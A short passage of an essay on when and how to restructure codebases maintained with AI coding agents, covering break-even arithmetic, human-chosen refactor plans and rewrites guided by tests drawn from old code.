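If restructuring takes three hours and saves six minutes per change, it makes up for the time spent after 30 changes. A prototype with five changes left can stay messy. A product that people will maintain for years should be restructured early, because agents would otherwise copy the messy code into new code.

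HumanLayer waited to see whether its agents would recover on their own, and apparently they didn't, so a developer probably has to decide when to restructure. The developer should also choose the new structure, because agents' own tidying tends to be cosmetic. For the chart, the instruction might be to move all legend code behind placeBox and delete the four copies. The agent adds no features and edits no tests until the restructuring is finished. The developer then repeats the standard small job to see whether it takes less work than before. If it doesn't, it is better to undo the restructuring.

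Sometimes rewriting the code takes less work than repairing it. The old version can then serve as a reference for the new one, as Bun's Zig code did for the port. A person first reviews the old version and decides which behaviour is right, and the agent turns those decisions into tests that run on both versions. Unlike in the port, the agent should copy only the behaviour, because the old structure is the reason for the rewrite.
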